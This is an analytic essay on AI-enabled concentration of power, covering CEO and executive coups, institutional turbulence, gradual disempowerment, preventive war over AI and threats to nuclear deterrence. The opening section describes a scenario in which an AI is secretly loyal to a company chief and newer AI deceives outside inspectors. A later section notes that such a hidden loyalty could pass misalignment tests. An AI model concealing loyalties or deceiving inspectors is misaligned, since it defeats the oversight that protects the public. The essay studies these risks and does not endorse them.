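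In the AI Futures Project's scenario *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, more than a year passes between the AI becoming loyal to the chief executive and its wide use in the economy, government and armed forces. The company is only three to six months ahead of its American rivals, so within six months a rival would have AI as capable as the first loyal system and could use it to examine a stored copy of that system. The plot stays hidden only if the company keeps inspectors away from old models or its newer AI can deceive them.

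A head of government can act openly and claim a lawful reason for every step. Having better AI than the opposition is useful but not essential, because nobody else can install software on the army's robots. The leader does need the robots to be deployed before laws limit them. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), which builds on the political scientist Milan Svolik's explanation of why rulers both need and fear their armed forces, argues that AI gives the state more power but makes its leader dependent on whoever supplies and runs the AI. This may be true even of a leader who no longer needs the generals.

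A spy agency with a large advantage in hacking could gain power by breaking into many military AI systems at once and disabling or redirecting them. A foreign enemy could try the same. The advantage might last only until someone fixed the security flaws it exploited, but that could be long enough if most of the army were already automated. Disabling the machines would achieve much less against an army made up mostly of people.

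Governments have long protected themselves by dividing armed power between rival forces. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* argues that the digital version of this division works only if no single coalition can block every path to recovery. For example, two rival forces offer little protection if the same contractor can shut down both.

The public does best when AI capabilities spread before anyone can build them into the state. 80,000 Hours describes several ways this could happen. Competition might keep strong models on sale to everyone, or the number of leading AI companies might grow if progress came to depend less on very expensive training. AI could also make direct democracy more practical by combining the preferences of millions of people.

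But wide access would not make power equal. Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* points out that a developer could sell its AI to everyone and still capture almost all the economic benefit. It also reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, so they can run far more copies of a model than any citizen. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that wide access also makes it harder to be sure that anyone can monitor dangerous capabilities.

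### How likely a seizure is, and whether it needs a coup

Davidson is most worried about countries such as China and Russia, where an executive coup would start at least half finished. He put the probability for the United States at 10%, which he called "very made up". He also suggested about a 40% chance that a leader would decide to do something egregious and about a 40% chance that the plan would succeed technically, which multiply to 16%. He added that the total should perhaps be higher, because either a company or the government could attempt a coup.

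The AI Futures Project's members estimate a 2% to 20% chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator of the world, assuming that AI itself doesn't take over. Their range covers only a chief executive gaining power worldwide, while Davidson's figure covers any AI-enabled coup in one country, so averaging the two would make no sense. Both are guesses by people who have thought hard about how a takeover could happen, and neither is based on a record of similar events.

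Power could also become concentrated without a coup. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* judges gradual consolidation more plausible than a coup, partly because it doesn't require AI systems to coordinate on their own. Hadshar similarly told podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025 that growing inequality and a declining ability to understand the world could be as dangerous as a deliberate seizure of power.

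80,000 Hours illustrates this with an invented company, Apex AI. The American government, fearing China, merges all AI development under one council and gives Apex three of its nine seats. Apex also supplies the AI that drafts the council's proposals and evaluates the options. When the president tries to block a merger that would benefit Apex, the council's economic models predict disaster and the attempt fails. By the end, the company's leaders could seize control openly but don't need to.

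For a few people to take control, every correction has to fail, including those from courts, elections, journalists and rival companies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues more generally that concentrated power doesn't prove permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the available corrections would fail. An analyst should therefore ask which correction would come first in a given country and what would stop it.

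### What outsiders know about AI companies

Leading companies use models internally before release. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, so at least one outside group could examine them. The known gaps between internal and public models are also only weeks or months, probably less time than company leaders would need to take control.

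The more of the research AI does, the fewer people would notice something wrong. People still set OpenAI's research priorities, and at Google DeepMind only about one code change in eight goes through without a person steering or contributing. Many people could therefore still notice a problem, but their number could fall quickly.

The amount of code a company writes is a poor guide to how much of its research AI does. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, used Anthropic's reported code output for the second quarter of 2026 to estimate how much faster its research had become, though he says some of his colleagues disagree with his method. A reader of his post pointed out that if researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and every project needs that work in the same proportion, code output can't more than double, however fast AI writes code. If output rises further, the company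 has also sped up the other work or is writing code it doesn't need, and in either case you can't tell from code output whether a person still reads the results.

Outside inspection depends heavily on what companies choose to share. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. One problem was a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions. METR also noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the company's case relied substantially on non-public evidence, only some of which METR had seen. Governments may know even less, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that their lack of oversight of internal AI systems would let people plotting to take control act quickly and in secret.

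METR's pilot looked for misalignment, not for people trying to seize power. A good test for misalignment might also reveal a hidden loyalty, but a model that openly obeyed the chief executive could pass it. Davidson suggests that people worried about coups should pay more attention to how companies and governments use their computing power for authorised work.

People have been able to check seizures of power by refusing to help, and Anthropic has tried to make its AI, Claude, do the same. In its constitution for Claude, the company asks the AI to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such seizures have always needed, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic asks. The constitution also forbids Claude to help any group seize extreme and illegitimate control, whatever Claude's instructions. But it doesn't fully cover Anthropic's specialised models. Lawfare, a publication on law and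 national security, objects that a true constitution sets out to protect the ruled by limiting the ruler's power, and that this one doesn't. Anthropic can also still rewrite the rules that require Claude to refuse it, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is too early to make the text hard to amend.

### Checks that could still stop a seizure

Competition is a strong obstacle to a takeover by one company. The leading American companies are currently close in AI capability, although the AI Futures Project assumes that one company has a commanding lead. Davidson thinks having even two independent companies would help a great deal, because each could inspect the other's AI for hidden loyalties. An army could also let one company's system operate a robot and give the other's the power to shut it down. Competition does much less to restrain a head of government,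 who could demand AI without safeguards from every company. Competition would also end if the government merged the leading projects.

States control force and law, so a government that discovered a plot could arrest the plotters and take over their data centres. This makes a company less likely to succeed in taking control, but it also makes control of the state more valuable. Davidson thinks a carefully designed central AI project could be safer than the current arrangement, in which few rules restrain the companies or the executive branch. He would still prefer several regulated projects.

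Staff can leave or speak out, and no chief executive could rely on thousands of employees to keep a coup secret. People who change jobs also carry knowledge between companies, which helps rivals keep up. But employees can only report what they see. Dividing staff into separate teams makes it harder for one team to teach a model to pass another team's tests, but it also means each employee sees less of the company's work.

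For the next few years, the best protection is probably that AI has to be deployed before anyone can use it to seize power. A model that exists only in a laboratory can't make arrests. Armies test new weapons before relying on them, and they would have to buy a great many autonomous ones before they could do without soldiers. A war or an arms race could shorten that process, though, and plotters might need to control only a few battalions if everyone else stayed out of the way.

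| Check | What would show that it is failing |
|---|---|
| Soldiers and officials who can refuse | Autonomous forces take orders from one office, and no court or legislature can stop them |
| Rival companies | One company's lead grows beyond a year, or every armed service relies on the same supplier |
| Courts and legislatures | The executive ignores rulings, or has advanced AI that the other branches can't get |
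| Staff | AI makes most code changes without human review, and fewer employees can see training records |
| Outside inspectors | Companies withhold their best internal models or stop sharing the evidence behind their safety claims |
| Slow deployment | Governments use emergency powers to skip testing of military or administrative AI |

Journalists and opposition parties could find some of these signs in procurement contracts, budgets and court records. Signs inside companies are harder to see, and the public may learn of them months late, as it did with Anthropic's faster pace in 2026.

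## Judging how much disruption institutions can absorb

Courts, legislatures and inspectors can stop a small group from taking control only if they keep working while AI changes society. They can fail even if nobody is trying to weaken them. A court with a five-year backlog restrains hardly anyone, and a parliament facing mass unemployment may give the government powers it would normally refuse. An analyst therefore has to estimate how much change institutions can absorb before power starts to shift to whoever can act fastest.

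### Turbulence as a separate factor

In a 2022 chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, Dafoe listed "Inequality, turbulence, and authoritarianism" as one of four clusters of extreme risk. The cluster can be read as a sequence that begins when labour's share of income falls and a few stars take most of the pay in each field, which erodes the relative equality that democracy depends on. AI-filtered communication leaves people more divided and easier to manipulate. These shocks could destabilise the social order and lead to radical alternatives. The tools of control that Dafoe warned about in his 2018 agenda could then make a totalitarian government harder to remove.

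A later wiki entry treats transition turbulence as a separate risk factor from inequality and authoritarianism. This is useful because each can occur without the others. A country can grow more unequal over 40 years without upheaval, and an established dictatorship can automate its police while daily life goes on as before.

Turbulence depends on the speed of change as well as the amount. Suppose 5% of the people in an occupation retire or move on each year. Employers can then shrink the occupation by 40% over ten years without dismissing anyone, by not replacing those who leave. If they have to shrink it that much in one year, about 35% of the workers lose their jobs. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that the costs of a transition rise with its speed. They note that some economists see this in the China Shock, the surge of Chinese imports that hit American manufacturing towns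 in the 2000s. Dafoe points out that workers can rarely insure themselves against such losses because the losses are hard to identify in advance.

### How disruption turns into power

Imagine a tribunal that hears appeals against welfare benefit decisions. It can decide 1,000 cases a week and receives 900. AI then makes it free to draft an appeal, and filings double to 1,800. The backlog grows by 800 cases a week, so after a year 41,600 cases are waiting and a new one takes nearly ten months to reach a judge. Claimants run out of money and stop trusting the tribunal. The minister issues an emergency order that suspends hearings and lets a contractor's AI system decide the simple cases. This clears the backlog, but two years later half the judges have left, only the contractor understands how the system decides, and returning to hearings would create another backlog.

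In this example, the minister and the contractor gained power because they could act within weeks, while parliament would have needed a year to reform the tribunal. Nobody had set out to take power. The case is invented, but Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, takes the danger seriously. On Forethought's podcast, he discussed "distributed denial of service" attacks on courts and regulators, in which an office gets more requests than it can handle and stops working.

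Presidents and prime ministers can often act fastest in an emergency, because the law usually gives emergency powers to them. In July 2021, during a pandemic and an economic crisis, President Kais Saied of Tunisia invoked emergency powers, dismissed the prime minister and suspended parliament. A year later he had a new constitution that greatly strengthened the presidency.

Security services gain power when people are frightened, and they can keep those gains secret. After the attacks of September 2001, the US National Security Agency began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress voted to end this only in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed it. Where citizens and authorities are in an uneasy truce over surveillance, Dafoe expects advances in AI to shift the balance further towards the state.

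Insurgent parties benefit when voters blame established parties for the disruption. If the insurgents win, they inherit whatever emergency powers their predecessors created. A large company can gain under any government if it sells a system that relieves overloaded offices.

Cunningham and colleagues warn that fast technological change may sharply increase the de facto power of those already at the top of politics for a while, and that they could use that time to bring institutions under their control. De facto power is what people can get done, whatever the law says. Six months would be long enough to appoint loyal judges for life or sign a 20-year contract, and either would outlast the temporary advantage. Cunningham and colleagues raise this as a possibility but don't model it, so they don't estimate how fast change has to be before capture becomes likely.

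Institutions can also absorb more disruption than this account suggests. The United States lost about 20 million jobs in April 2020, yet total household income rose that month because the government sent people money. The extra unemployment benefits ended in 2021, as planned. A rich state with good credit can evidently replace a lot of lost income for a year or two. But in 2020 nearly everyone expected the jobs to come back. A government that paid people through an AI transition would have to decide how long to keep paying, and who should bear the cost if the jobs never returned.

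### Which comes first, institutional failure or superintelligence

In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Order of AI Risks Matters* (2023), Hammond argues that AI will disrupt institutions well before anyone builds superintelligence. AI only has to match human experts, because its owners can then copy it into billions of artificial workers. Institutions could start to fail even earlier, and people would later need those same institutions to manage superintelligence. Hammond thinks that if humanity mishandles superintelligence, the likely reason is that it has already mishandled the weaker AI that came before.

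Hammond imagines an extreme timeline, with 5,000 years of economic history squeezed into a couple of months, but his own reasoning gives reason to doubt it. He uses the Solow model, a standard model of economic growth in which doubling both workers and capital doubles output. If labour earns 60% of income, doubling the workers alone raises output by only about 52%. Hammond accepts that capital will be the limit, and factories and power stations take years to build. However, an institution can fail long before the economy doubles. Free legal drafting alone was enough to make the tribunal in the example fail.

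Hammond's claim that institutions will fail before superintelligence arrives is easier to defend than his timing, though it isn't certain. It requires a period of perhaps several years in which human-level AI spreads widely and nothing much stronger exists. On Forethought's silent path, superintelligence arrives while courts and ministries still look normal, and institutions fail afterwards or not at all.

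Hammond develops the political side in the second part of the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023). He recalls that around 2000, people who worried about internet safety were thinking of identity theft and child exploitation. The internet's indirect effects on politics were much larger, and he expects the same of AI. Private organisations will adopt it faster than liberal governments, partly because constitutions restrain governments more than companies. For example, if AI made lie detection almost perfect, the American Constitution's protection against self-incrimination would restrain the government, but an employer could secretly record and analyse a worker's face, and a law against doing so would be very hard to enforce.

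Hammond concludes that liberal governments will grow weaker relative to the rest of society and will be tempted to clamp down once they notice. He borrows the "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only while state and society are roughly balanced. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes the two ways out of the corridor. A "despotic Leviathan" is a state that AI has made too strong, and an "absent Leviathan" is one that has lost its legitimacy to private groups with better AI.

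The third part of *AI and Leviathan* uses New York's taxis as a small example of the second. Their share of trips fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years as passengers switched to ride-hailing apps. Much of the control over who could drive, and on what terms, passed from a public commission to private platforms. The city later recovered some authority by limiting the number of ride-hailing vehicles and setting minimum pay for drivers, which it could do because the technology had stopped changing so quickly.

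New technology has also strengthened states. Hammond cites a study that found the American federal bureaucracy grew between 1817 and 1905 as railways and telegraphs let politicians monitor distant officials. So an analyst can't assume that AI will weaken governments, and would do better to compare how quickly officials and private groups in each country are adopting it.

### When a state no longer needs its people's work

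People could also lose influence without any crisis. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states have served people reasonably well because people steer them openly, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and, less visibly, because all three depend on human work. Governments need people's taxes, and they need soldiers and officials, who might refuse an order. If AI does the work, that dependence disappears. People also become less able to steer openly, since without wages they have little to spend and nothing to gain from a strike. This could happen even if every AI system did what its owner wanted and no politician tried to seize power.

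The closest comparison is with rentier states, whose governments live mainly on income such as oil revenue. These governments need little from their citizens and can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position. Norway is an exception. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and the money has not undone its institutions. The order may therefore matter here too, because institutions that are strong before a windfall arrives may survive it when weak ones would not.

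Kulveit and colleagues think that taxing AI and sharing the proceeds, much as governments supported households in 2020, would move the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens who live on government payments would lose their leverage as taxpayers, and the government would gain leverage over them. Kulveit and colleagues add that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

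Good wages would not prove that workers are safe. In the paper's simplified model, which is based on earlier economic simulations, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it takes over the last. Kulveit and colleagues would rather track people's influence directly, with measures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make and the amount of money that AI spends without supervision.

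Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in such scenarios every feedback loop makes matters worse and hardly anyone fights back. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines two decades later. In 2023 Hollywood's writers went on strike partly over AI. AI often threatens the jobs of skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the Luddites were.

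Resistance may even come before the technology. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a case where people expect a breakthrough and react so strongly that they change how AI develops or prevent the breakthrough altogether. Such a revolt could succeed or fail, and a failed one might strengthen the existing order for decades.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They reply that people may notice what is happening, but companies can spend their growing profits on influencing politics and opinion, and a state with advanced AI might shut down protests before they grow. The history of the Luddites supports both sides, since workers did resist, but the government sent troops and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Jedlička doesn't specify when resistance succeeds, but it surely depends partly on timing. The Hollywood writers won limits on AI because the studios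 still needed writers. A strike by people whom AI can already replace would achieve much less, so workers who want lasting protections have to win them before AI can do their jobs.

### What the figures from late 2026 can show

No economic figure from late 2026 shows AI overwhelming a country's institutions, though several show strains to which AI has contributed.

The most striking figure is employees' share of American income. The International Business Times reported in December that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, which put 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. However, the share had been drifting down for decades before chatbots existed, and it can fall even when every worker gets a pay rise. If pay grows by 3% and total income by 5%, labour's share drops from 50% to about 49%. The boom in data centres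 and chips has raised some companies' profits, so AI may have lowered the share without replacing anyone. The 49.6% is also not comparable with the 60% that Kulveit and colleagues give for labour's historical share, because their wider measure includes some of the earnings of self-employed people.

Productivity figures don't suggest mass replacement either. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had grown 2.1% in a year, at the low end of the range for annual growth over the past two years. If companies had replaced many workers with AI and kept up production, output per hour should have risen faster. The executives who told researchers that AI had not yet affected their firms also expected it to have little effect over the next three years. According to Cunningham and colleagues, their average forecast was that AI would raise productivity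 by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, which implies about 0.6% less labour. But they made those forecasts before the strongest models of 2026 came out. Job losses concentrated in a few occupations are also hard to see in national averages. If 200,000 translators and illustrators lost all their work, they would make up only about 0.1% of the American workforce.

Public opinion has moved ahead of AI's economic effects. In a poll that AP-NORC published in October, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. Few of the 64% can have lost a job to AI, so most are probably reacting to news, to what they see AI do and to what they expect. That fits Jedlička's claim that people act on their interpretation of a technology, whatever its measured effects. A poll can't show how many would change their vote over AI, but some people have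 already acted. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Reuters reported in late November that the Bank of England sees borrowing for AI as a growing risk to the financial system. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". AI investment would clearly be a cause of a resulting financial crash, even if AI's abilities were not. A crash could come because AI earned less than investors had hoped, so slow progress can cause turbulence too. Finance ministries and central banks would then have to act within days, and companies with plenty of cash could buy their failed rivals' data centres cheaply.

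### Whether institutions set the pace

By contrast, Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will do more to determine when society feels the effects. AI may well find new drugs faster, for example, but clinical trials will still take years. Institutions therefore provide stability during the transition. The effects can still be large even if they arrive slowly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by two of the same researchers, counts electricity and the internet, like AI, as "normal" technologies.

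They don't defend every delay. They criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and want to find out whether drug testing can become faster without becoming more dangerous. They think institutions need serious reform as well as protection, and that society's resilience to shocks is the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

If they are right, there will be less turbulence than Hammond expects, and more power will stay with those who control the bottlenecks, such as regulators, professional bodies and large employers. The argument is strongest where an institution decides for itself whether to use AI. A hospital, for example, can refuse a diagnostic system until the trials are finished. But institutions can't control how quickly other people's use of AI brings new demands and attacks. A court can't stop people from using AI to draft lawsuits, and a bank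 can't stop criminals from using it to look for weaknesses. Capabilities that need nobody's permission are the most likely to cause turbulence, so an analyst should note, for each capability on the list, whose permission its users need.

Dafoe suggests that to cope with such demands, an institution needs authority over the right territory and subject, legitimacy among the people affected, technical and administrative competence, and enough influence to change behaviour. A traffic safety agency has most of these for self-driving cars, although it has to learn new ways of testing them. If AI agents on foreign servers flood a country's courts with claims, it is unclear which institution has any of them. The less a problem resembles those that an existing, trusted institution already handles, the harder it is to adapt. Adapting is harder still when the problem becomes part of an existing political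 conflict, because each side then focuses on opposing the other rather than on the problem.

How much disruption institutions can absorb also depends on how quickly they respond. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, but could not use it to fine the makers of general-purpose AI models until August 2026, more than five years later. If a capability spread from its first holder to criminals within two years, they would have it before a process that long was half finished.

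### Disruption that removes incumbents

Some institutions that fail under pressure deserve to fail. Dafoe writes that general-purpose technologies give groups, companies and countries the chance to rise as well as fall. The printing press helped religious reformers challenge the Catholic Church's authority, and it contributed to the impersonal legal institutions on which modern individual rights depend. But Hammond, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, stresses that decades of war came in between. AI could weaken incumbents with less harm. If reliable legal advice cost almost nothing, a tenant could contest an eviction that only a landlord's lawyers would have understood before. A surge of such cases could overwhelm a court, but it may consist largely of people claiming what the law already owes them.

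The Arab Spring of 2011, in which protesters organised partly through social media, shows how differently the same kind of disruption can affect governments. Tunisians removed a president who had ruled for 23 years and had a working democracy for the next decade, until President Saied suspended parliament. Egyptians removed their president too, but the army was back in charge by 2013, and the new ruler was much like the old one. China's leaders watched both revolts and, as Hammond notes, invested more in internet surveillance, which left their government stronger.

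Slowing AI down would therefore protect courts and parliaments worth keeping, but also some rulers who ought to fall. Which effect matters more depends partly on how far a government has already automated its police and army. Tunisia's president fled in 2011 after the army declined to save him. Turbulence threatens rulers as much as it helps them while they still need soldiers who can refuse orders. Once those forces are automated, a ruler can exploit the emergency with much less fear of an uprising.

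## Anticipating how rivals respond to an expected loss of power

A government that expects to fall behind in AI can act before that happens. Economic denial, which Sytsma simulated, is one of its milder options. It could also steal the leader's models, sabotage the leader's data centres or go to war. An analyst who has estimated one country's lead therefore also needs to know what its rival expects to lose, how soon, and what the rival could still do to prevent that.

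### A promise that nobody can enforce

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is almost always a deal that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that rational governments sometimes fail to reach such a deal partly because of a commitment problem. A rising state may sincerely promise not to exploit its future strength, but once it is stronger it can demand more, and no court can enforce the promise. The declining state foresees this and may fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

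A declining state can go to war even if both governments know everything about each other and neither wants war for its own sake. In Fearon's account, it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. German leaders in 1914 worried about the growth of the Russian army. A stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans without attacking anyone, and neither Germany nor its ally Austria-Hungary could have held Russia to a promise of restraint.

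A short calculation shows when this leads to war. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1 in each period, such as influence over a region, and the winner of a war gets all of it from then on. Let q₁ be the declining state's chance of winning today and q₂ its chance from the next period onwards. Let c be the cost of war per period and d the weight the state gives to the future. It fights if

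q₁ − c > (1 − d) + d(q₂ − c)

The left side is the declining state's payoff from fighting now, and the right side is the most it can get from peace. The rising state can give up everything in this period, but this period counts for only 1 − d of the total. From the next period onwards, the rising state will leave the declining state only q₂ − c, just enough to keep it from fighting.

With d = 0.9 and c = 0.1, fighting now is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to the declining state if it has a 60% chance of winning. If that chance will fall to 20%, peace is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so the state fights. If it will fall only to 55%, peace is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.505, so the state doesn't fight.

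The formula assumes, as Fearon does, that the rising state sets the terms. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, lets the declining state make the offers, so it can keep everything except what the rising state could get by fighting. If war costs each side 0.1, the two versions compare as follows:

| Chance of winning falls from 60% to | Value of fighting now | Value of peace if the rising state sets the terms | Value of peace if the declining state sets the terms |
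|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.19: war | 0.37: war |
| 45% | 0.5 | 0.415: war | 0.595: peace |
| 55% | 0.5 | 0.505: peace | 0.685: peace |

In the middle row, the outcome can depend on who has the better bargaining position, even when everyone agrees on how far power will shift.

Powell also shows that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power within one period is larger than the surplus that peace creates. Here the surplus is the 0.2 that the two states save by not fighting. If the declining state's chance of winning drops to 20%, the rising state's value from fighting goes from 0.3 to 0.7, or 0.63 after discounting. That shift of 0.33 is larger than the surplus. If the chance drops only to 55%, the shift is 0.015, which is smaller than the surplus.

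### Why speed matters apart from size

Now suppose the declining state's chance still falls from 60% to 20%, but in eight steps of five percentage points. In every period peace is worth slightly more than fighting, so neither version leads to war. The rising state can compensate its rival for each step. If the rising state sets the terms, it has to leave its rival 95% of the prize in the first period, which is a large concession but a possible one. To compensate for the whole fall at once, it would have to give up 410% of the prize, which is impossible.

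Slow shifts can still lead to war. With steps of six points instead of five, the declining state would fight in the first period if its rival set the terms. Krainin (2015) found that relatively slow but persistent shifts can cause preventive war, sometimes only after a delay.

A period in this calculation is roughly the time the two sides need to strike a new deal. If diplomats take a year to renegotiate and AI changes the balance of power in three months, the whole change happens within one period. Faster AI progress can therefore make war more likely even if it leads to the same final balance. Tools that help governments negotiate and verify agreements would make war less likely, provided they arrived before the balance changed.

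A rising state can also limit its own rise. Fearon points out that when a European state gained territory, the other powers expected it to let its rivals gain some too. States sometimes did so, which reduced the incentive to attack them. An AI leader could likewise sell chips to its rival or postpone a data centre. But the chips might help the rival overtake it, and the rival would want proof that the postponed work hadn't moved to another building.

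Surprise attacks raise a different commitment problem. Suppose a state would win 70% of the time if it struck first and 40% if its rival did, and the two sides' combined losses from war would equal 20% of the prize's value. The 30-point advantage from striking first is larger than those losses, so no division of the prize gives both sides a reason to wait. AI that could disable a rival's command network without warning might create such an advantage. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes war by itself, since European governments had lived in peace with the same weapons until July 1914. He thinks it is more likely to make other disputes harder to settle.

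### Who might attack over AI

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war before one state develops it. A state that is not behind might also attack. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, considers both states that fight to deny rivals the advantages of AGI and states that fight to secure those advantages for themselves.

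*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, contains differing views on how large the danger of an attack is. One contributor, Karl Mueller, lists the possible targets: data centres, chip factories, power lines, the models themselves, and even researchers and investors. He argues that what leaders believe about AI matters more for peace than how close AGI actually is, since a government could attack because it wrongly believes a rival has made a breakthrough, or could ignore a real one.

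China's leaders might not want to stop American AI. Mueller suggests that they could let American companies do the expensive exploratory research, steal or copy the results, and count on China to put them to better use. Sabotage would then destroy work that China hoped to benefit from. This strategy fits Ding's view that adoption matters more than invention, and it is most plausible while China is only months behind. If China's leaders came to think that the American lead was self-reinforcing and that China could no longer keep up by copying, they would have much less reason to hold back.

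### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose using states' fear of falling behind as a source of stability. They describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. Insiders could corrupt a training run, hackers could damage a data centre's power supply or cooling, and as a last resort missiles could destroy the building. The three think this threat already exists because AI projects are easy to disrupt. To make it more predictable, they propose clarifying which actions would lead to which responses, building data centres far from cities and using AI to help inspect projects.

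The proposal addresses the commitment problem. The leader doesn't have to promise to behave well after it wins, because its rivals can stop it from winning. Their threat to do so should work best if the leader chooses the shift in power and others can see it. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* discusses research by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro on states that change the balance of power by investing in weapons. If rivals can see the investment, the threat of attack deters the state from making it. If they can't, the state may hope to hide the weapon until it is too late to stop, and its rivals may attack on mere suspicion.

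The most serious difficulty is therefore that AI progress is hard to see. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, notes that it takes place in data, code and private computing clusters, with nothing comparable to a count of missiles. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, is more hopeful because advanced chips come from a handful of suppliers, and large data centres use enough power and land for outsiders to find them. But he doubts that outsiders can tell whether a data centre is doing permitted work. Even after METR's study inside Anthropic, the best evidence about the speedup in the company's research is still secret.

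It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. A nuclear test is a distinct event, but an AI company that automates its own research may not pass any obvious milestone. A rival that waits for proof of superintelligence will probably act too late, but attacking at the first sign of faster research may mean bombing a commercial data centre that also serves hospitals. Deterrence can still be useful when thresholds are vague, since nuclear powers have also left their red lines vague, but the vagueness makes it easier for each side to believe that it is still below the other's threshold.

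Escalation is the remaining worry. Sabotage is tempting partly because it takes few resources and is deniable, which also makes it hard to deter. Mueller notes that a state has little reason to hold back from an attack that takes few resources, even if it will probably fail. The calculation above is consistent with this. If the declining state sets the terms and each side loses 0.1 by going to war, it fights only if its chance of winning will fall from 60% to below about 34%. If each side loses 0.02 by fighting, a fall to 51% is enough. The attacks would be less destructive but more frequent, and each one would give the victim a reason to retaliate. A victim that can't identify the attacker may retaliate against the wrong country.

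The threat of sabotage might also weaken over time. Companies can keep copies of their models in many places, and governments can bury or disguise data centres, so a rival would need larger attacks to achieve the same delay. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a real incentive for sabotage, and it would be naive to expect no government to act on it. Its plan for keeping the peace is weaker because it needs good information about secret projects. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes replacing threats of attack with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. That would leave more room for error, but restraint would face the commitment problem again unless each side could check what the other was doing.

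### Whether AI could undermine nuclear retaliation

A declining state has less to fear from the future if it has nuclear weapons, because it can still respond to an invasion by destroying its enemy's cities. The stakes of an AI race therefore depend heavily on whether AI could take that ability away. In a November 2025 discussion with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described three ways AI could do this, each of which depends on different capabilities arriving first.

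| Route | What would have to come first | What a defender could do | Whether the defender would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy all the weapons at once | AI that tracks every submarine and mobile launcher at the same time | Use decoys, netting and jamming, and move launchers faster | Probably, if the attacker fills the sea with sensors, but not if it only gets better at analysing data it already has |
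| Cut leaders off from their weapons | AI that breaks into command networks and stays hidden | Isolate the networks and keep backup channels | Perhaps only during the attack |
| Shoot down the retaliation | Defences that stop nearly every warhead | Build more missiles, add decoys or deliver bombs another way | Probably, since missile defences take a lot of construction |

AI would probably find mobile launchers before it found submarines. Governments already have more satellite images than their analysts can examine, and machine learning is well suited to spotting known vehicles in them. Submarines are much harder to find because they hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, radar hardly works under water, and the noise they make is faint compared with that of the sea. According to Winter-Levy, nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. A country that relied mainly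 on launchers might therefore feel threatened years before one with a good submarine fleet.

Destroying most of a rival's nuclear-armed submarines isn't enough to prevent retaliation, because Winter-Levy says one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. If an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one survives is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. To have a 99% chance of destroying all ten, the attacker would need about 99.9% reliability against each. Its leaders would have to trust that estimate, because they could never test the whole plan in advance.

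The Carnegie researchers think hacking may be the most plausible route, because command networks are vulnerable in ways that deep bunkers aren't. But Fearon pointed out in 2025, in the RAND and Pennsylvania collection, that disabling a command network is temporary. The attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the network recovered. The defender could separate its networks from the internet more strictly or send orders with codes printed on paper. Fearon adds that countries can deliver nuclear bombs without missiles, for instance by hiding them on the seabed or smuggling them in as criminals smuggle drugs.

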